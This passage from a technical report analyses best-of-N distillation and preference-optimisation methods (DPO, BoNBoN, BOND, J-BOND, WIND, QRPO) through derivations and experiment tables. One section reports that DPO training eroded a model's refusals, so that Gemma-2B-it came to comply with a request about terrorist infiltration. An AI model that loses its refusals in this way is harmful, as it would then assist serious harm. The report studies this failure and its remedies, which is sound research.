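The paper's synthetic experiment used 16 items, with a small neural network as the true reward and independent samples as the rejected responses. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. As the theory predicts, this reversed with more pairs. From 8,192 pairs on, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was ahead of N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

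The test on real text used prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, generated the responses, and an existing reward model served as the judge. Pukdee and colleagues then trained a new reward model on pairs in which both responses came from the same N samples. The new model was as accurate with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The N = 16 dataset needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated responses (32,768 compared with 16,384). Worst-of-N negatives did better than random ones when there were few pairs, and about equally well when there were many. The pattern was broadly the same for three other base models.

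A smaller N never overtook a larger one on UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less there because the test pairs are not spread evenly over all responses. That explanation is plausible, but the synthetic experiment is still the only evidence that a large N can do harm.

Pukdee and colleagues' advice to use a large N when labels are scarce also depends on how much work each label takes. Finding the best of N responses with a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16, because each comparison eliminates one response. They give the figure as log₂ N, which is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs at N = 16 would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as the 8,192 pairs at N = 2. A large N saves labelling effort only if people can pick out the best of many responses at a glance, which Pukdee and colleagues consider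 realistic for images, or if a program does the judging.

They also tested the between-mass idea by changing how often the reference model's responses fell in a given band of scores, using 512 pairs built with N = 4. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses helped most and adding high-scoring ones hurt substantially, as they had predicted. On school mathematics problems, removing medium-scoring responses helped. They attribute this to the base model already being strong. That explanation fits the theory, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

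Connectivity also helps to explain differences between existing datasets. For *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
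| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the narrowest margins but beat the two datasets with low connectivity. UltraFeedback, which had wide margins and fairly high connectivity, came first, but it also had the advantage of being tested on prompts similar to its own. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin, connectivity and prompt similarity.

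All of these experiments measure whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, and none trains a policy. In the tests on real text, the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, whereas DPO typically changes the whole model. Ranking accuracy also doesn't determine which distribution DPO would train the policy towards. The rewards learned from best-of-2 and best-of-16 data put all responses in the same order, but at β = 0.1 the first leads to best-of-11 and the second to best-of-151.

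## The squared-loss objective on best and worst samples

DPO has no finite optimum on best-and-worst pairs because the winner always beats the loser. Gui and colleagues train on the same pairs with a loss that asks for a specific gap between the two. They add ordinary supervised training on the winners and call the combination BoNBoN. For N draws, the objective is

α · (average of −log π(best)) + (1 − α) · (average of (h − T)²)

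where h, as in IPO, is the amount by which training has changed the log-ratio of the best response to the worst. T is a target that depends only on N, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term is smallest when π is the best-of-N distribution, because it equals KL(π_BoN ‖ π) plus a constant that does not depend on π. In principle this term would be enough by itself, but Gui and colleagues found that it improved the reference model only marginally. They attributed this to inefficient use of data, since it uses only the winner of the N draws. The second term adds the loser. The best-of-N distribution does not minimise this second term, although Gui and colleagues say that it minimises both and that the terms therefore do not conflict.

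### The target gap

Gui and colleagues choose T as the average value of h under the best-of-N policy. When every response is rare, that policy multiplies a response's probability by N·u^(N−1), so for one pair

h = (N − 1) · ( log u_best − log u_worst )

The quantiles of the N draws are N uniform random numbers. The logarithm of the largest averages −1/N, and the logarithm of the smallest averages −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). Subtracting removes the 1/N and leaves

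T = (N − 1) · ( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) )

IPO's target is 1/(2β), so choosing N also fixes β:

| N | Target gap T | Corresponding β |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| 16 | 49.8 | 0.010 |

A developer therefore has no β to tune. When Amini and colleagues describe the method, they mistakenly give this constant as 1/T instead of T. The two values are equal at N = 2, but at N = 8 an implementation that followed their formula would aim for a gap about 330 times too small.

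### The minimiser for N = 2

The constant matches the average gap under best-of-N, but the gap varies a great deal from pair to pair. With N = 2, the gap should be 0.69 for a pair at the 100th and 50th percentiles and 3.9 for a pair at the 50th and 1st percentiles, while the squared loss pushes both gaps towards 1.

The following calculation was done for this report and does not come from a published paper. A brief search found no published correction of Gui and colleagues' claim.

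Take N = 2 and write f(u) for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of a response at quantile u. Its partner in a pair is another draw from the reference model. The partner ranks lower with probability u, and the loss then wants f(u) to be 1 above the partner's value. With probability 1 − u the partner ranks higher, and the loss wants f(u) to be 1 below it. A squared error is smallest at the average of what it is asked to match, so

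f(u) = (average of f) + u − (1 − u) = 2u + constant

The minimiser is therefore the tilt exp(2u), which is IPO's optimum for a noiseless judge at β = 0.5. Best-of-2 has f(u) = log u + constant, which does not satisfy the condition.

A quicker check is to compare the losses directly. Given the larger of two uniform numbers between 0 and 1, the smaller is uniformly distributed between 0 and that number, so under best-of-2 the gap h follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The target is also 1, so the average squared distance from it is 1. By this measure best-of-2 is no better than the untrained reference model, which has the same loss because h = 0 for every pair. Halving best-of-2's log-ratios would cut its loss to 0.5.

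| Policy | Squared loss, N = 2 | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.193 |
| Tilt exp(2u) | 0.333 | 0.657 | 0.152 |

For practical purposes, the two trained policies are close. The tilt stays slightly closer to the reference model and wins slightly less often. No policy with the same KL divergence from the reference model could win more often than the tilt. In the four-response example, the squared loss gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.17, 0.28 and 0.46, compared with 0.06, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44 under best-of-2.

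The minimiser's average gap is only 2/3 because the pairs cannot all meet the same target. If D is 1 above C, and C is 1 above B, then D is 2 above B, but the loss sets a target of 1 for that pair too. Fisch and colleagues point out the same oddity in IPO. When three responses are compared only with their neighbours, IPO puts the top response above the bottom one by twice the target gap. Adding a direct comparison between top and bottom, which agrees with the other two, shrinks that distance to 4/3 of the target.

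The result for N = 2 also depends on the best and worst coming from the same two draws, as they do in Gui and colleagues' procedure. If the worst came from a separate pair of draws, the minimiser would be exp(1.5u), which is further from best-of-2.

### Larger N

For any N, reversing the ranking shows that the minimiser cannot be best-of-N. Replacing every quantile u by 1 − u swaps the roles of best and worst but leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged. The minimiser's log-weight must therefore rise as much from the bottom of the ranking to the median as from the median to the top. Under best-of-N, it rises far more in the lower half.

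At N = 2 this difference costs about one percentage point of win rate. At N = 8 it matters much more. Solving the same condition numerically gives a policy that is almost a step at the median:

| Quantile of the response | Change in probability, best-of-8 | Change in probability, squared-loss minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | × 8 | × 3.0 |
| 0.90 | × 3.8 | × 2.7 |
| 0.75 | × 1.1 | × 2.5 |
| 0.50 | × 0.06 | × 0.0003 |

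The best of eight draws lies above the median and the worst below it, except in the one set in 128 where all eight fall on the same side. A policy that puts a gap of 18.15 between the two halves, and treats all responses within a half alike, therefore meets the target exactly in 127 pairs out of 128. Separating excellent responses from merely good ones can lower the loss only a little further.

This minimiser has a squared loss of 1.9, against 74 for best-of-8 and 329 for the reference model. Its win rate is about 0.81 and its KL divergence about 0.88, compared with 0.889 and 1.204 for best-of-8. Another policy with the same KL divergence could win about 85% of the time, so the minimiser falls short of the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Minimising the squared loss therefore approximates best-of-N reasonably well at N = 2 but poorly at N = 8.

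In practice, training may not reach this minimiser. Gui and colleagues report a win rate of around 85% for a model trained with N = 8, which is higher than the minimiser would achieve. Their model probably did not reach it because a network with shared parameters cannot easily produce a sharp step at the median of every prompt's ranking.

### How much the mixing weight matters

Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005 in all their experiments so the two terms contribute about equally to the total. The weight has to be small because the log-probability of a whole response is a large negative number. For example, a response with a log-probability of −200 adds 0.005 × 200 = 1 to the total.

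But a term can be large and still have little influence on where the minimum lies. Most of −log π(best) comes from the many ways to phrase an answer, and no training can remove that part. Only the remainder, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), depends on the policy. At the squared loss's minimiser for N = 2, this remainder is 0.02, and its weight α is 0.005.

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the supervised term therefore hardly moves the optimum. For N = 2, it changes each response's log-weight by less than 0.001. A developer who wanted BoNBoN to target best-of-N itself would need either a much larger α, which would lose much of the efficiency the pairs provide, or a separate target for each pair, which would require estimating the quantiles. The small α is useful for a different purpose in the realistic case where the pairs do not determine the policy.

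### How both probabilities can fall

Suppose the reference model gives the best and worst responses in a pair a probability of 0.01 each. With N = 2, training meets the target if it changes these to 0.0146 and 0.0054. It also meets the target if it changes them to 0.0010 and 0.00037, which moves almost 0.019 of probability to other responses. The squared loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Gui and colleagues describe the second outcome as a way for the optimiser to cheat.

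This could not happen with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, because every response would appear in some pair and the ratios together would determine all the probabilities. A real dataset contains only a tiny share of the possible responses, so the policy has the same freedom that Fisch and colleagues found in DPO's optima.

Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) defines it as training that makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones but lowers the preferred responses' absolute probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes it as DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses towards zero.

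Best-and-worst pairs are especially prone to making the winner less likely, because the target gap is so large. Under exact best-of-8, the winner's log-probability is on average 1.20 higher than under the reference model and the loser's is 16.95 lower, so nearly all of the 18.15 gap comes from pushing the loser down. Winner and loser answer the same prompt and come from the same model, so they often share much of their wording, and an update that lowers one tends to affect the other. If a tenth of the loser's fall carried over to the winner, the winner would end up less likely than before training.

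*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) looked for such spillover directly. After a single training step on one pair, the preferred response and others with a similar meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and unrelated responses barely changed. Training on many pairs at once had less regular effects, and the paper suggests that spillover may be one cause of displacement. A response preferred in one pair can resemble responses rejected in several others, and training on each of those pairs lowers its probability.

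### Where the lost probability goes

Fisch and colleagues study the question in a model simple enough to solve. It draws every word of a response independently from the same set of word probabilities. Suppose its vocabulary is "yes", "no", "I", "can" and "help", each with an initial probability of 0.2. The preferred response is "yes I can help" and the rejected one is "no I can help". Both responses start with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.0016.

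The words "I", "can" and "help" appear in both responses, so they cancel from the ratio and the loss gives the model no reason to keep them. Gradient descent raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by the same amount. Since the five probabilities must add up to one, a large rise in "yes" takes probability from the three shared words as well. Training until the gap reaches BoNBoN's target has these results:

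| Target gap | "yes I can help" | "no I can help" | "yes yes yes yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1 (N = 2) | 0.0022 | 0.0008 | 0.010 |
| 5.5 (N = 4) | 0.00013 | 0.0000005 | 0.49 |
| 18.15 (N = 8) | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.999 |

A finite target therefore stops displacement eventually but does not prevent it, and for N = 8 the stopping point comes far too late. DPO with a noiseless judge has no stopping point.

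Fisch and colleagues prove that, in this model, DPO training keeps lowering an upper limit on the preferred response's probability, although the probability itself can rise at first, as the row for N = 2 shows. They also prove that the probability moves to strings that repeat the word that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. The fall is fastest when the two responses are nearly the same, so stopping training early enough for similar pairs leaves dissimilar pairs underfitted.

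A real language model takes context into account and would be unlikely to answer "yes yes yes yes", but the lost probability still has to go to other responses. Gui and colleagues found that the squared loss on its own tended to make very long responses more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that probability moved from preferred responses to ones with the opposite meaning, and that a model being trained to refuse unsafe requests became more willing to comply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* describes one of these cases, in which Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google, at first refused to list steps for a terrorist organisation to infiltrate a government agency but could comply after DPO training.

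This can happen when both responses in a pair are refusals and one is worded better than the other. Lowering the probability of the worse refusal can also lower the probability of refusing in general.

### Remedies

BoNBoN's supervised term removes the fault in the five-word example because its loss goes to infinity as the preferred response's probability goes to zero. Any positive α moves the optimum to a policy that gives "yes", "I", "can" and "help" a probability of almost 0.25 each and "no" nearly none. The gap still reaches 18.15, but the preferred response now has a probability of 0.0039, more than twice its original value. The two terms do not conflict here because the squared loss is the same for every policy that meets its target, so even a small weight on the supervised term determines which of those policies is optimal.

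However, a small weight may take many training steps to have this effect. The supervised term also adds a risk, because a large enough model could lower it by memorising the winners in the data word for word. As with DPO, developers rely on stopping training before that happens.

Fisch and colleagues add a different term to DPO, the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, which reverses the direction of the usual penalty. This term becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference model can produce. To analyse its effect, they approximate it with a term that rewards the policy for the log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected response in each pair. Under this approximation, the gap has a finite optimum even for a noiseless judge. In their summarisation experiments, however, this version of DPO had no advantage over fitting the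 policy to a separate reward model's scores. BoNBoN rewards the log-probability of the winner only, which suits best-of-N better because losers are supposed to become rare.

Other researchers change the data. *Unintentional Unalignment* traces the failures to pairs whose responses are too similar, and introduces a score for this similarity based on the model's internal representations of the two responses. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the model from losing its refusals. This filter could also help with BoNBoN's data, because taking the best and worst of many draws guarantees a difference in reward but not in wording.

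*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the collapse to the implicit reward not accounting for responses outside the pair, and adds a term that keeps the combined probability of the two responses constant. In the earlier pair, where each response had probability 0.01, a gap of 1 would then require probabilities of 0.0146 and 0.0054. This constraint is right on average for best-of-2, because two responses that are equally likely under the reference model have, on average, the same combined probability under best-of-2. For best-of-8, the combined probability should roughly double, so keeping it constant would prevent a collapse but also hold the winners below their best-of-8 probabilities.

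*ACPO* (2026) treats preferred and rejected responses unequally when training models that work with both images and text. Under standard DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose briefly, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. With ACPO's constraint, it stayed fairly steady, and most of the change was in the reward of the rejected responses. In best-of-N with large N, most of the gap between the two rewards likewise comes from the rejected response, although ACPO was not designed to reproduce best-of-N.

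*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* also alters the optimisation itself, replacing the KL penalty with other measures of change drawn from a broader family. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) does so by nesting one optimisation problem inside another. Most of these remedies start from DPO on general preference data. Keeping the preferred response likely is a weaker requirement than matching best-of-N, because a policy could meet it by raising every winner's probability by the same factor, whereas best-of-N would raise a winner at the 99th percentile much more than one at the 80th.

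## Training a model to match the best-of-N distribution

A DPO-type loss on best-and-worst pairs has a different target from the best-of-N distribution, and for large N the two are some distance apart. A more direct approach starts from the formula for the best-of-N distribution and trains the policy to reduce a divergence from that distribution. Sessa and colleagues call their method BOND, for best-of-N distillation, and Amini and colleagues call theirs variational best-of-N. In both methods, the policy keeps generating new responses during training and a reward model scores them. DPO avoids both steps.

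### Two directions of divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so it can measure the distance between the policy and best-of-N in two ways.

The forward divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), is an average over best-of-N winners, so supervised training on those winners reduces it, as in the first term of BoNBoN's objective. Sessa and colleagues point out that the developers of Meta's Llama 2 models proposed this method in 2023. It needs no quantiles, but each training example requires generating N responses. When Amini and colleagues tried the method on film reviews, they could not get a good trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference model.

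The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), is an average over the policy's own responses. Its gradient is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of

∇log π(y) · log( π(y) / π_BoN(y) )

When every response is rare, log π_BoN(y) equals log π_ref(y) + (N − 1)·log u + log N. The constant log N has no effect on the average gradient, so this becomes

−(N − 1) · ∇log π(y) · [ log u − (1/(N − 1)) · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

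Moving against this gradient is the same as running REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with the log-quantile as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). The term in brackets is the response's return, which is its reward minus the penalty for change.

If the policy matches the best-of-N distribution, every response has the same return, −log N/(N − 1), which is about −0.30 for N = 8. A response with a higher return than this is less likely under the policy than under best-of-N, so training should make it more likely.

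An unrestricted policy would minimise both divergences by matching best-of-N exactly. A real network can't, and then the choice matters. The forward divergence is large when the policy seldom gives responses that best-of-N often gives, so minimising it spreads the policy out. The backward divergence is large when the policy gives responses that best-of-N avoids, so minimising it concentrates the policy, sometimes until it has lost most of its diversity. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence:

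(1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

### One BOND update

With N = 8, the reference model generates eight responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes a supervised training example.

The policy then generates its own response, y. To estimate its quantile, BOND compares its score with the scores of 16 responses from the reference model. If y scores at least as high as 12 of them, the estimate is 0.75, and its logarithm is −0.29. Suppose the policy gives y 1.5 times the probability that the reference model does. The penalty is then log(1.5)/7, or 0.06, and the return is −0.35.

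BOND subtracts the average return of the other responses in the batch from each response's return, which makes the gradient less noisy. If that average is −0.50, y's return is 0.15 higher, so the update raises y's probability. The total change to the policy's weights is w times this step plus (1 − w) times the supervised step. The reward model and the reference model do not change.

Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of a response's quantile. For a response at the 90th percentile, the standard error is 0.075. Best-of-N weights a response by u^(N−1), where u is its quantile, so estimating u as 0.975 when it is 0.9 makes the weight 1.75 times too large at N = 8 and 3.3 times too large at N = 16. Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one of their reasons for keeping N small.

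Sessa and colleagues also tried learning the quantile by fine-tuning a copy of the reference model to predict whether a fresh reference sample would score no higher than y. They used one such sample per prompt in each batch. With N = 8, BOND did about as well with this predictor as with counting samples. A predictor can use what it learned from similar prompts, whereas counting has to be redone for each prompt.

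### The quantile or its logarithm

The published version of BOND is inconsistent about its reward. Sessa and colleagues derive the log-quantile, then write that in practice they use the estimated quantile without the logarithm. Later, they give the logarithm of the estimate as the reward. The July 2024 preprint has the same discrepancy.

The two rewards lead to different targets. For N = 8 and rare responses:

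| Reward | Target weight | Win rate | KL divergence | Top response | Median response | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log u | u⁷ | 88.9% | 1.20 | × 8 | × 0.06 | 1.25 million times less likely |
| u | exp(7u) | 85.8% | 0.95 | × 7 | × 0.21 | 78 times less likely |

The second target is the one IPO has with a noiseless judge and β = 1/7. Sessa and colleagues probably intended the logarithm, since only the logarithm gives best-of-N. But the plain quantile is more practical in one respect, because it doesn't need a floor. When y scores below all 16 reference samples, the estimated quantile is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

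Anyone reimplementing BOND has to choose between the two targets, and the experiments would not easily show which one the paper used. The KL divergence from the second target to the first is only 0.08, and the supervised half of the objective pulls the policy towards best-of-N in either case.

### The summarisation experiments

Sessa and colleagues tested the mixture on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was a small fine-tuned T5 model from Google, and the reward model checked whether the article supports the summary. They set N = 8 and compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1. Every 500 steps, they estimated both divergences from best-of-8 using 32 samples per prompt.

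The mixture (w = 0.5) did well on both divergences. It also raised the log-quantile of the policy's summaries about as much as the backward divergence alone, while the forward divergence alone raised it less. The pattern was the same for N = 4 and N = 16. This is good evidence that supervised training on winners is not enough by itself, although it comes from one task and a small model.

### Variational best-of-N

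Amini and colleagues use only the backward divergence and keep the reference model fixed. They optimise either the exact divergence or its lower bound, in which the reward is the logarithm of the strict quantile. They do this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

The reference model never changes, so sampling from it once per prompt before training gives scores that every run can reuse. N is only a parameter in the objective, so training towards best-of-100 needs no more samples than training towards best-of-10, though it does need more accurate quantiles, for the reason already given.

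To find out how many samples are enough, they compared estimates from M samples with estimates from 600, using a statistical test on each of 5,000 prompts. The test found a difference for only 6% of prompts with M = 5, and for none with M = 250. The result for M = 5 is weak evidence that 5 samples are enough, because a test on so few samples can detect only very large errors. On the prompts where it found a difference, the largest gap between the two estimates averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

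In training runs with N = 10, sampling 32 responses per prompt took ten minutes on one graphics processor. The resulting model was competitive with models trained using more samples, although more samples generally helped.

In a second test, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with N = 100 and 200 samples per prompt. They fitted a smooth curve to the estimated log-quantiles, which also keeps the reward finite for the worst responses. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model that was not used in training. At low sampling temperatures (where a model mostly picks its most likely tokens), variational best-of-N had a clearly higher win rate than PPO on the usual KL-regularised reward. At higher temperatures the two performed about equally. They tried only one setting for each objective, so another β might have narrowed the gap. Actual best-of-100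 sampling beat both at every temperature, so the distillation was far from complete.

### Many small steps

If each round distils perfectly, M rounds of best-of-N distillation give best-of-N^M, because the best of N winners, each the best of N draws, is the best of N² draws. Ten rounds of best-of-2, for example, give best-of-1,024.

Iterative BOND uses this to avoid a large N. A copy of the policy, called the anchor, replaces the reference model in generating the candidates and supplying the samples for the quantiles. The anchor starts as the reference model, and from time to time the current policy replaces it.

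On XSum, Sessa and colleagues replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps. Ordinary BOND with N = 4, 8 or 16 soon stopped improving, soonest for the smallest N, while iterative BOND with 2 or 4 draws kept gaining reward. Iteration therefore takes less compute to reach targets far from the original model, but the two methods had about the same reward at the same KL divergence from that model.

### J-BOND

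J-BOND is the version Sessa and colleagues designed for larger models, where generating text takes most of the time. It uses best-of-2 and needs three responses per prompt, one from the policy and two from the anchor. The better anchor response is the supervised example. The policy's response gets a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.

This looks very crude, but it works well on average. A response at quantile u loses to both anchor responses with probability (1 − u)², so its average reward is −2.77·(1 − u)². Sessa and colleagues chose the constant to make this equal to log u at the median. It stays close elsewhere too:

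| Quantile | log u | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0 | −∞ | −2.77 |

The target this reward implies has a win rate of 67.6% and a KL divergence of 0.21, compared with 66.7% and 0.19 for best-of-2. The two differ mainly in the worst responses, which keep about 12% of their original probability under the reward's target. The reward is still extremely noisy for a single prompt, and training relies on averaging over many prompts.

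The anchor's weights are a running average of the policy's weights, with the current policy contributing 2% at each step. On Gemma 7B, this raised the reward as fast as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. J-BOND can also include a penalty for moving away from the anchor. The published pseudocode gives this penalty the wrong sign, which would push the policy away from the anchor. In the experiments, a larger penalty did slow the policy down, so the actual code presumably uses the correct sign.

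Sessa and colleagues then compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE on the KL-regularised reward, at four values of β from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND had a higher reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE at any of these values. It didn't need a β, but the developer still has to decide when to stop training, because the policy keeps moving. The log-quantile reward may not explain all of the difference, because REINFORCE also differed from J-BOND in having a fixed reference model, two responses per prompt and no supervised term.

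Google used J-BOND for several released models, including Gemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma. Sessa and colleagues report that Gemma 1.1 7B beat Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in far more than their last stage of training.

### Where repeated distillation ends

With no penalty for change, repeating best-of-N for ever gives a policy that only ever produces a top-ranked response. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, work out what happens when there is a penalty. After each round of best-of-n, they mix the winners' distribution with the current policy and the reference model. When every response is rare, the mixed policy is

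π_new ∝ π^(1/(1+βη)) · π_ref^(βη/(1+βη)) · exp( η·log u / (1 + βη) )

where u is the quantile under the current policy π, and η sets the step size.

They prove that this process converges to an equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither can gain by changing on its own. A response's score is the logarithm of the probability that it is at least as good as a response from the other policy. Each policy maximises its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model.

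The logarithm makes this game awkward to analyse and can give it several equilibria, so Yang and colleagues compare it with a simpler game in which each policy maximises its plain win rate, with the same penalty. An update for the simpler game is the formula above with u in place of log u. BOND's reward has the same two alternatives, log u and u.

As β goes to zero, the two games' equilibria approach each other. In the four-response example, the theorem implies that the differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most 0.023 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 the theorem gives no useful bound, but the equilibria are still close. D has a probability of 1 in the log game and about 0.98 in the other.

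For a language model, the guarantee is very weak. It depends on the reference model's probability of giving a top response, and with a million equally likely responses it is uninformative unless β is below about 0.00000002. Yang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 responses per prompt, in which the equilibria were very close for small β. This suggests that the bound is loose, but a language model can write far more than 100 responses to a prompt.

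### Self-play and repeated DPO

The plain win-rate game connects distillation with self-play, in which a policy trains against its own responses. Its equilibrium satisfies

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y beats a response from π\*) / β )

This is IPO's optimum with the opponents drawn from the policy itself. Self-play methods such as SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) also look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They estimate win rates and use them to reweight the current policy. Iterated best-of-N does nearly the same by repeatedly selecting the best of N samples.

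Yang and colleagues use this connection to make training cheaper. SPPO compares several responses per prompt to estimate each win rate. Their own method, WIND (win rate dominance), needs only two, because a squared loss averages the noisy results of single comparisons. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three rounds of 20,000 prompts:

| Method | School maths (GSM8k), rounds 1 and 3 | Common sense (HellaSwag), rounds 1 and 3 | Chat (MT-Bench), rounds 1 and 3 |
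|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 75.4, 74.9 | 79.8, 80.9 | 8.03, 7.91 |
| Variant of J-BOND | 76.1, 76.1 | 77.7, 77.4 | 7.86, 7.78 |
| WIND | 75.8, 77.2 | 78.7, 79.3 | 7.99, 8.20 |

WIND was the only method to improve on all three tests, but the differences were small and reported without error bars. The reduction in time spent generating data was clearer.

Developers repeat DPO in much the same way. They generate new pairs from the latest policy, make that policy the new reference model and train again. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, note that Meta trained its Llama 3 models this way for several rounds, with β = 0.1. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry, each round multiplies a response's weight by exp(r/β), so M rounds have the same target as one round with β/M. Keeping β at 0.1 therefore lets the policy move further from the original model with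 each round.

When the winners are best-of-N samples and the negatives are independent samples, both from the latest policy, a round of DPO at β = 1 has the same target as a round of BOND. At β = 0.1 and N = 2, the target is best-of-11 after one round and would be best-of-1,331 after three, although real training stops well short of that.

### A score for each response

DPO trains on the difference between two responses' log-probabilities, so it can widen that difference while both responses become less likely. BOND also compares responses, but it uses the reference samples only to measure how good the policy's response is and doesn't train the policy to make them less likely. Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, BOND scores responses that the policy generates, so any odd text that training makes more likely soon appears among them and gets a low score.

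Matrenok and colleagues get a score for each response without generating text during training. DPO needs pairs of responses to cancel the constant Z, which would be infeasible to estimate directly. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples for normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1.

Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with the quantile. The quantiles of the reference model's responses are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the prompt, so Z has a simple exact value:

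Z = average of exp(u/β) = β · ( e^(1/β) − 1 )

QRPO then trains on single responses with the loss

( u − β log Z − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) )²

Every response now has its own target. At β = 0.1, a top response should become ten times as likely as under the reference model, one at the 77th percentile should stay equally likely, and a median one should become one-fifteenth as likely. A policy that made a top response less likely would move further from that response's target and increase the loss.

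The optimal policy is the reference model tilted by exp(u/β), which is also the optimum for IPO when the judge is noiseless and the opponents are drawn from the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues describe it as an approximation to best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1 this formula gives N = 11, but measured by KL divergence the policy is closer to best-of-9. The difference hardly matters at the much smaller values of β that gave many of their best models.

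Replacing u with log u in the loss, with Z = 1/N and β = 1/(N − 1), would make best-of-N the exact target, but this did slightly worse in preliminary tests. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that the two versions behave differently during training even when their optima are similar. Noise in the estimates of the quantile u may also contribute. An estimate of u is right on average even when it comes from a single reference sample, and the squared loss averages out the errors. But the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average and can be infinite.

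The method needed only 1 to 20 reference samples per prompt. More samples steadily improved the result when the reference model had generated the training responses, but one to three were enough when a stronger model had generated them. In that case most of the training responses probably beat every reference sample, so they get an estimated quantile of 1 and the same target. The method then comes close to imitating the stronger model, and the quantiles contribute little.

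## Errors in the reward model and in the labels

Errors in the reward model or the preference labels carry over into the targets of best-of-N sampling and DPO. An error affects best-of-N only if it changes which sampled response ranks first, and its size makes no further difference. Size does matter for DPO's target, the exponential tilt, where one badly overrated response can take most of the probability. DPO trains no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can be wrong about responses that its preference pairs do not cover.

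### One overrated response

Suppose the four-response example has a fifth response, E, which sounds convincing but is worthless. The reference model gives E 1% of the time and each of the others 24.75% of the time. E's true reward is 0, the same as A's, but the judge scores it higher. The judge scores the other four correctly. How often each target returns E depends on its score:

| Judge's score for E | Best-of-16 | Exponential tilt, β = 1 | Exponential tilt, β = 0.1 |
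|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 3.1 | 14.9% | 2.8% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 14.9% | 16.1% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 96.6% | over 99.99% |

The fairest comparison is between best-of-16 and the tilt at β = 0.1, because both return D at least 98% of the time when the judge is correct.

With best-of-16, E's probability depends mainly on whether its score exceeds D's score of 3. Raising E's score from 2.9 to 3.1 makes E about 70 times as likely, and raising it from 3.1 to 10 changes nothing. Best-of-N can raise a probability at most N-fold, so E's share cannot exceed 16%. The tilt has no such limit. At β = 0.1, even a response with a probability of one in a million would need a score of only 4.24 to become as likely as D. Actual training may never reach that result, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy generates, and the policy may never generate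 such a rare one.

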